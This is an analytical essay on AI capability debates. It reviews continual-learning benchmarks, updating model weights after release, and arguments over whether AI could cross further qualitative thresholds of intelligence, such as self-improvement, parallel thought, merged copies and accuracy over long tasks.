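Others doubt that the bottleneck is so serious. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that, in his experience, once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem is solved for good. A person has to do the learning, but only once, and everyone can copy the result. This works well for stable tasks but less well for jobs in which the important knowledge keeps changing or nobody has written it down.

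Another objection is that learning continually matters less than learning from few examples. A model that updated itself every night would still be a poor substitute for an employee if it needed thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from one.

Patel sharpened his argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by pointing out that developers were paying for training exercises that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that these exercises are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But training a model in common skills could be worthwhile even if it could learn them later, just as companies prefer to hire people who already know Excel. Patel expected laboratories to release some form of continual learning in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take another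 five to ten years.

### Learning from one task to the next

By mid-2026 researchers had begun to measure how much systems learn from experience while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can try up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the names change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

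To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system without any memory of earlier problems. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement the memory produced:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent. The best gain in the study was about that size:

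| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in its window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Keeps the whole history in its window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
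| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE and the notes, but Mem0 did just as well as the history with the same model. The result may also depend on the length of the sequences, which had only tens of problems, so the history could often stay in the context window. The history of a year of work would not fit, and the system would need a way to select what to keep.

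The gains from more memory were clear in a task about radio signals, where a system mainly has to keep a list of transmitters that have gone silent. They were close to zero in a task about disease studies, where it has to find a hidden pattern in misleading data. Systems also held on to early beliefs after feedback had shown those beliefs to be wrong. More memory helped them keep facts, but it did much less to help them form a better theory from those facts.

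*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is a harder test. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and a system must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. When systems that failed could read feedback and try once more, they typically improved by only 5.3 percentage points.

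These low figures are weaker evidence of a failure to learn than they appear. Suppose a system learned nothing but passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached. It would complete all five in about 24 per cent of tasks and pass about 46 per cent of assignments overall, close to the actual results. The exam shows that long sequences of professional work are still difficult, but we would need a comparison like the one in *Continual Learning Bench* to tell how much of the difficulty is in learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to AI research by measuring whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how well it does.

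### Changing the weights after release

All these systems learned by saving text. The alternative is to change the weights, so that new knowledge becomes part of the model and can affect its answers without being looked up. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2025, in which a model writes its own training notes and then trains on them. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test solved more than 70 per cent after using this method. That is a qualitative gain on one family of puzzles, like the student SF's gain on digits, but it doesn't show that the model improved at anything else.

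The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, which researchers have known about since 1989. The same weights store many things at once, so training on new material can damage what a model learned earlier. Adding a page to a file, by contrast, leaves the other pages unchanged.

DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* reports a proposal by Google researchers to let models "sleep". While awake, a model keeps new information in temporary memory. During sleep, it stops taking input, moves the information into small new modules so the existing weights can stay unchanged, and practises on examples it generated. The new modules would add capacity as well as knowledge, so a fair test would have to compare the model with one that had the same extra capacity from the start.

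Some companies already retrain models on data from their use. Inc. Russia describes a start-up called Trajectory, whose customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it performs and use that data to retrain it. People control the process, which is meant to improve the model at each customer's work, such as analysing contracts. The leading general models, however, have weights that stay fixed after release, as Mint points out.

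AI systems that learn after release have made modest gains by saving text and large but narrow gains by changing their weights. It is still unknown whether such learning could bring broad gains. A useful experiment would be to give two copies of a model the same year of experience, one as searchable files and the other as changes to its weights, and then test both on problems that don't reveal which part of that experience is relevant. If the copy with changed weights did better, its advantage would be like that of a scientist who has learned a thousand facts over one who only has them written on cards.

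## Do further major transitions in intelligence remain?

Longer context windows, better harnesses and learning after release could make an AI system far more capable than any person and still leave it thinking in much the same way. Some writers believe superintelligence could never be more than this. Others expect another transition, after which AI would understand things that people cannot.

### The same intelligence with better equipment

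DragonGod, Deutsch and Ruthenis all think that humans crossed the last threshold when they became able to think about anything. Jennings reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Superintelligence or Super-Equipped Intelligence?*, where he writes that "The 'super' is in the equipment, not the intelligence." He says that people who predict superintelligence point to faster processing, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge. He argues that these only let a system do the same kinds of thinking with better resources, just as a dragster is much faster than a bicycle but is still a wheeled vehicle.

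Jennings tries to show that no higher form of intelligence is possible by listing every possible way of thinking. He defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, for example when information is incomplete or two demands conflict. The constraints can concern resources, information or structure, and a mind can respond by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising. He derives eight modes of thinking from these categories and holds that there are no others.

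Three kinds of constraint and four kinds of response make twelve combinations, so Jennings has to rule out four to arrive at eight. The categories are also very broad. Dividing responses into changing the problem and changing yourself would cover every possible response too, but we couldn't use that division to work out how capable a mind can become.

Even a complete list of a system's operations would not determine what it can compute. Giving a one-stack machine a second stack makes it as powerful as a Turing machine, although it still only adds symbols to a stack and removes them.

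Jennings accepts that more computing power changes which outcomes a system can reach. He compares this to a crane, which still only lifts things, although it lifts them to heights no person could. But a city needs cranes to build skyscrapers. If an AI solved problems that humans could never solve in the time they had, that would be a qualitative gain, whether or not the AI used a new mode of thinking.

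He also argues that if a system produces something it could not explain to people even in principle, the output is not a superior solution and may be noise. This test is too strict. A rocket flies even though nobody can explain it to a chimpanzee. People can often tell that an answer is right without understanding it, by running a proof through a proof assistant or trying a drug on patients, and noise would not pass such checks.

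### Abilities that every human might lack

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence begins with people who lack a single mental ability. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions one of Bostrom's examples, that autism can make social life difficult for people who do well at other things. Congenital amusia, a lifelong inability to recognise tunes, is a clearer case. Someone with amusia may be an excellent engineer, but that skill does not help her hear a melody. If some people lack abilities that others have, there may also be abilities that all humans lack without noticing, because nobody has them. *Superintelligence 5* suggests listing talents that humans could have had but don't, and working out what people would do with them. One might be seeing at a glance how six variables interact. Even Halford's experienced readers could not do this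 with five.

People can often work around a missing ability, but only when the problem leaves enough time for the workaround. The engineer could eventually identify a tune by looking at its frequencies on a screen. But she couldn't improvise with a jazz band, because she would have to respond within a fraction of a second.

Bostrom's other example is animals that cannot acquire human abilities even when people train them intensively. Sotala points out that in each example, the animal or person has the same opportunity to observe and learn as everyone else but cannot use the observations to predict which actions will work. This makes the idea easier to test, since researchers could give humans and an AI the same observations and see which learns to make these predictions.

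The argument makes it quite likely that a mind could have abilities humans lack, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that another major transition is possible. A person cured of amusia would gain music and little else, while language made law, engineering and science possible. Another major transition would require a new ability that many others depend on, and nothing about amusia suggests that such an ability exists.

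Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with critics that intelligence is not a single quantity, that adding hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for AI to stop close to the human level, since it does not share the limits of biological brains. They say there is a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees even though human intelligence also has many limits, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

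This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a gap requires a single scale of intelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that another gap *could* open. They do not say what would produce it, and their argument is compatible with an AI that beats humans at everything through speed and memory alone.

### What a chimpanzee could have argued

One of DragonGod's readers asked which part of the case against a further transition a chimpanzee could not have made by comparing itself with an ant. The chimpanzee might have noted that it fishes for termites with a stick and learns new techniques by watching others. It could then have looked for something as far above itself as it was above the ant, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that chimpanzees were at the top, because it could not imagine algebra.

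DragonGod called this argument a powerful intuition pump but was not convinced. The obvious reply is that no chimpanzee could make this or any other argument, and that the ability to reason about minds in general may be a sign that a mind has crossed the last threshold.

Universality gives a reason for the ceiling, so the objection should have less force against it than against a mere failure to imagine anything higher. But the only proven part of universality concerns computation, and DragonGod grants that part even to ants. The chimpanzee could therefore have argued that apes and ants are both universal computers, that nothing computes more than a universal computer, and that no higher kind of mind is possible. To block this argument for chimpanzees while keeping it for humans, DragonGod needs the further claim that humans can learn or explain anything, which is still a conjecture.

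Another reader offered a thought experiment to test how firmly people believe that conjecture. A very powerful being puts you in a simulated universe with unlimited resources, eternal youth and a copy of everything humans have ever written. You have to find the exit. It isn't disguised, and a superintelligence would find it after trying the few thousand options that seemed most obvious to it. You can bring in other people, but nobody cleverer than you. Are you sure you would succeed?

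If humans can understand anything, you should be confident of finding the exit. Most people would probably hesitate, and one person who answered expected to fail. Their doubts don't prove much, because the story assumes that some solutions are obvious to a superior mind but not to humans. The story is more useful as an illustration of what such a difference would look like. With unlimited time, you might find the exit by trying everything, but the superintelligence would be better at knowing what to try first.

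### Many threads of thought in one mind

DragonGod thought a mind that could follow many lines of thought at once might be an exception. One reader described an AI that was good at every field, combined them in ways no single expert could, and worked on millions of tasks in parallel.

A computer with one processor can imitate many lines of thought by switching between them, so a single thread could eventually solve any problem that a mind with a thousand threads can. The mind with a thousand threads can finish at most about a thousand times sooner, and it will gain much less if the work does not divide well. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, where one person thinking ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would finish only a little sooner than one.

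Threads in one mind would have an important advantage over a team of people, because they could share a memory. A chemist and an economist have to explain their results to each other, and each has to guess which ones the other would find relevant. How the threads are connected matters more than how many there are. If some part of the mind could consider what all the threads were doing at once, it would in effect have a much larger working memory, and might see relations among more variables than humans can grasp. If the threads only sent each other summaries, the mind would be more like a well-run company.

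### Copies that merge what they learn

Developers can copy an AI as often as they like, and *Superintelligence 5* notes that some forms of AI could also share memories. Suppose a thousand copies each spend a year learning a different trade and then merge what they have learned. Each would have a thousand years of experience, which no person could acquire in a lifetime. Jennings replies that people can pool their knowledge too, only more slowly and with more difficulty. But a human team cannot combine a thousand years of experience in one memory, which could let one person recall a fact from one trade while working in another.

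Today's systems cannot do this. Copies of a language model can pass each other text, but each has to fit that text into its context window, and training one model on what a thousand copies have learned could damage what it learned earlier.

It is also unclear how much merging would speed up discovery. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so having a thousand times more scientists did not increase the amount of important work. The commenter blamed organisation, since researchers can read only a small share of what their colleagues publish. Copies that merged their memories would largely avoid this problem.

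Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two large, perfect sheets with another material between them, attaching wires in exact positions and destroying the surface underneath, without leaving a wrinkle. If this is the main reason for the decline, merged copies would still face increasingly hard problems. The first commenter had not published the data, and another commenter knew of no evidence that clearly favoured one explanation over the others.

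### Minds that rewrite themselves

An AI might be able to redesign its own program, which people cannot do with their neurons. This would not extend what it could compute in principle, because a universal machine can already run every program, including any improved version of itself. But it might help the AI find a better program. If the number of steps that program needed grew much more slowly with the size of the problem, the AI would become different in kind in the looser sense.

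In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, leading "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. Then each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its rate of improvement, and intelligence at time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*. Between times 10 and 100 it would increase about twentyfold. If it instead doubled in every unit of time, it would increase by a factor of about 10²⁷. Both machines can rewrite themselves, so that ability does not determine which kind of growth occurs.

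*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that the argument for an intelligence explosion uses "intelligence" in more than one sense. If it means everything humans can do, it includes designing AI, but it covers many separate skills, so there is no single quantity to grow exponentially. If it means a single quantity like IQ, it could grow exponentially, but a machine with a high score might be useless at designing AI. A commenter correctly replied that an AI could improve several skills at once. The objection shows that an explosion is not inevitable, but does not rule one out.

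Even a machine that improved quickly might never cross a further threshold. Evolution produced the human brain without foresight, and no chimpanzee designed it. If the next level of intelligence is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's, an AI with roughly human understanding might need luck, or a very long blind search, to reach it.

### Quantum computers

An ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can, but a quantum computer can solve some problems in far fewer steps. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that it could factor whole numbers in a time that grows as a fixed power of their number of digits. The time taken by the best known ordinary methods grows faster than any fixed power. This is a gain in kind in the looser sense, unless someone finds a much better ordinary method.

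For a general search, the gain is smaller. Grover's algorithm can find one item among a trillion in about a million steps. If a planner has ten options at each move and examines every sequence, the algorithm would let it look twice as far ahead in the same number of steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, argues that mathematical limits apply to every possible mind. If P is not equal to NP, as most researchers believe, then some problems, including many in scheduling and planning, have answers that are quick to check but no method that finds them quickly in every case. But a limit on the hardest cases often has little bearing on useful ones. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.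 Raye is right that a superintelligence could not remove these limits, but it could still be much better than humans at finding the cases that are easier than they look.

### Humans and AI as one individual

The candidates so far are all single minds or groups of copies. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers whether humans and AI could combine, as two microbes did when one became the ancestor of mitochondria. An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces, varies and passes on its traits, so that natural selection acts on it as a whole.

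In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes three possible routes:

- **Lasting AI infrastructure.** AI systems that don't reproduce could influence how people communicate and make decisions, and so change which human groups do well. This alters natural selection but does not create a new individual.
- **Partnership with AI lineages.** AI systems could make copies that vary and compete, and some of these lineages could come to depend on humans for reproduction, and humans on them.
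- **Inheritance.** Parents could pass an AI to their children as part of their upbringing. If families with different AIs had different numbers of children, selection would act on the family and its AI together.

None of this has happened yet. Present systems are closest to the first route, since companies update them repeatedly but the systems have no offspring. People also get their AI from a company rather than from their parents, and millions of unrelated users share the same one. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey's paper describes how scientists could recognise such a transition but does not predict one.

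Such a union would be a major transition in evolution but not necessarily in intelligence, following Saberi's distinction between transitions in life and in cognition. The new individual might solve no problem that humans using AI as a tool could not already solve, and its members might lose independence, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Selection would also take many human generations to shape it, while AI systems can change greatly within a year. This candidate is therefore the most certain to count as a major transition, but also the least relevant to what AI can do in the next few decades.

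Quantum computers and self-editing do not extend the limits of computation. Shared threads and merged memories seem more likely to extend what a mind can understand, because they could combine knowledge now held in separate minds. But nobody has shown that they would produce a range of new abilities comparable to those that followed language.

### How much a difference of degree can do

An AI does not need to cross another threshold to do things that humans can't. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that digital components could be ten million times as fast as neurons. A mind that could use all that speed would do a century of human thinking in about five minutes. It would still have to wait for the outside world, and a one-day laboratory experiment would seem to take 27,000 years. Speed alone would therefore help much more in mathematics than in medicine, which relies on experiments.

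Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects. Suppose a plan has many steps and fails if any of them goes wrong:

| Success at each step | Steps with even odds of finishing | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.99 per cent would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it turns a thousand-step project from nearly hopeless into fairly safe. The less accurate system could also succeed if it tried about 23,000 times, provided that each attempt used few resources and did little damage, and that someone could recognise a success. If a failed attempt destroys a factory or a patient's health, the system gets only one try and would almost certainly fail.

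In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to AI agents, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks they can complete. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, so its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 52 seconds. The half-life gets longer as agents improve, but the model has no threshold.

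Ord's model assumes that agents cannot recover from mistakes. Someone who is right 99 per cent of the time but catches and corrects nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99.9 per cent, and can carry out plans ten times as long. Ord noted that human success fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts, and one possible reason is that people are better at correcting themselves. An agent that became as good as people at correcting itself might seem to have crossed a threshold, even if it had only started checking its work regularly.

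Extra computing does much less for problems that require a search. If there are ten options at each move, looking one move further ahead means examining ten times as many positions, so a thousandfold increase in computing buys only three more moves. Better judgement about which options to ignore is worth far more:

| Options worth considering | Moves ahead with a billion positions | Moves ahead with a trillion positions |
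|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 | 39 |

A planner that can narrow ten options down to three at each step can look twice as far ahead as one that considers all ten, using the same computer. The second planner would need a billion times more computation to look as far ahead as the first.

Prediction has similar limits, but Sotala sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Sotala is responding to critics of superintelligence who argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

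Sotala also cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well with experience, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend not to. Experts in the first group repeat similar tasks and get quick, clear feedback on them. A superintelligence would also need feedback to learn, so its lead over humans might be small in fields that provide little of it, at least until it found a better way to measure results.

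Differences of degree can therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on the problem. Greater accuracy extends long plans in proportion, but more computing power adds very little to an exhaustive search. An AI that was ahead in all these respects could defeat or replace humans in many areas even if a human could eventually follow every thought it had. Several of DragonGod's readers made this point. One compared it to a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The two have the same kind of brain, but the lord has no idea what is happening.

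### A sudden break or steady accumulation

If a major threshold is still ahead, progress in AI should at some point break away from its earlier trend. If the last threshold is already behind us, progress should come from many separate improvements. However, humans and AI may be in different positions. Ruthenis thinks that there is nothing above human generality *and* that AI has not reached it yet, and so expects a sharp break when it does. The forecast depends on two questions:

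| | No threshold above humans | A threshold above humans |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has already reached human generality** | Steady accumulation | Accumulation, then a break |
| **AI has not reached it** | A break, then accumulation | Possibly two breaks |

Crossing a threshold does not have to cause an immediate jump. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis points out that people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. But Ruthenis worries that developers already train models with far more computing power than general intelligence needs. If so, the first general AI could go from weak to strongly superhuman within a few steps of one training run. This scenario is possible, but it depends on Ruthenis's view that generality is all or nothing.

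The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *The Betterness Explosion*, defends the opposite forecast with a parody. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, improves the theory, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" describes many different things and no theory improves them all. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same. Making something broadly smarter requires improving many separate abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

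He allows one exception. If something has been holding back many abilities at once, removing it can improve them all, as when a drugged person sobers up. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in a harness that kept its earlier reasoning, which may be an example.

Hanson gives good reason to doubt that intelligence has a single secret, but he probably underestimated how general an improvement can be. Since he wrote, developers have made language models better at most tests at once by training larger models on more text. That took a great deal of money and many technical improvements rather than one theory, which supports his view in one respect. Human evolution is harder for him to explain if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that a general increase in capacity improved memory, language and toolmaking together.

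Steady accumulation can be fast. If AI systems became twice as capable by some measure every six months, they would be about a thousand times as capable after five years, without crossing any threshold. In *Value Explosions Are Rare*, Hanson himself makes an exception for the world as a whole, where many small improvements have made further improvements easier. Progress could also be slow after a sudden break, since an AI of a new kind would still have to wait for experiments, factories and permission.

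Whether further major transitions remain matters less for safety than people on both sides sometimes suggest. Jennings hopes his view will make AI risk more manageable, because researchers can study familiar faults in familiar kinds of thinking. But he also describes an ordinary fault operating at electronic speed, with control over essential systems, and doing damage across a civilisation before anyone notices, and understanding that fault afterwards would not help much.

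The question matters more to people who count on superintelligence to solve problems that humans have failed to solve. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) discusses the argument that it is worth making climate change worse for a while to build an AI that will then fix it. The paper concludes that the risk is not justified, because we do not have enough reason to think such an AI is close. Rapid progress alone would not answer this objection, because an AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming and still be of limited help with climate change, which is partly a problem of politics and building power stations.

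### Observations that would separate the views

Individual impressive or foolish answers are poor evidence for or against a major transition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even an extremely capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to humans, and that an excellent score on a test like an IQ test doesn't show broad ability. A jump in an overall index is also hard to interpret, as it was when reasoning models arrived.

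It would be more informative to make the same problem longer, as the Tower of Hanoi experiments did. If models improve by steady accumulation, each new model should fail at a greater length than the last, but still fail. In Ord's terms, the half-life should grow. If a model had crossed a threshold, its success rate should stop falling with length over a very wide range, including lengths far beyond those in its training. The change should appear in several unrelated kinds of problem at about the same time. Researchers would also have to check that the model had not begun to use an outside program or a better way to correct errors.

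Developers could test whether an AI's lead over human experts comes from its speed and memory. They could limit the AI to the number of words an expert might think or write in a month, give the AI and the experts the same reference books, and compare them on new research problems. If the lead disappeared, it had come from speed and memory. If the AI still solved problems that none of the experts could, its advantage would have to come from its knowledge or its way of thinking. Setting fair limits would be difficult because the model's weights already contain far more facts than any person knows.

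The most direct test would use a discovery made by an AI and confirmed by people. Experts would study it for a year with the AI as their teacher, then try to apply its central idea to related problems. If they succeeded, the idea was within human understanding, even if humans would have taken centuries to find it. If they could only check the result line by line, the AI might be a bad teacher, or the discovery might have no central idea, like a long list of separate cases. A second AI could help rule out both explanations. If it could solve the related problems after the same lessons, there was an idea to learn and the lessons were good enough to teach it. Repeated human failures in many fields, despite good teaching and plenty of time, would then be much better evidence of a further transition than any benchmark score.
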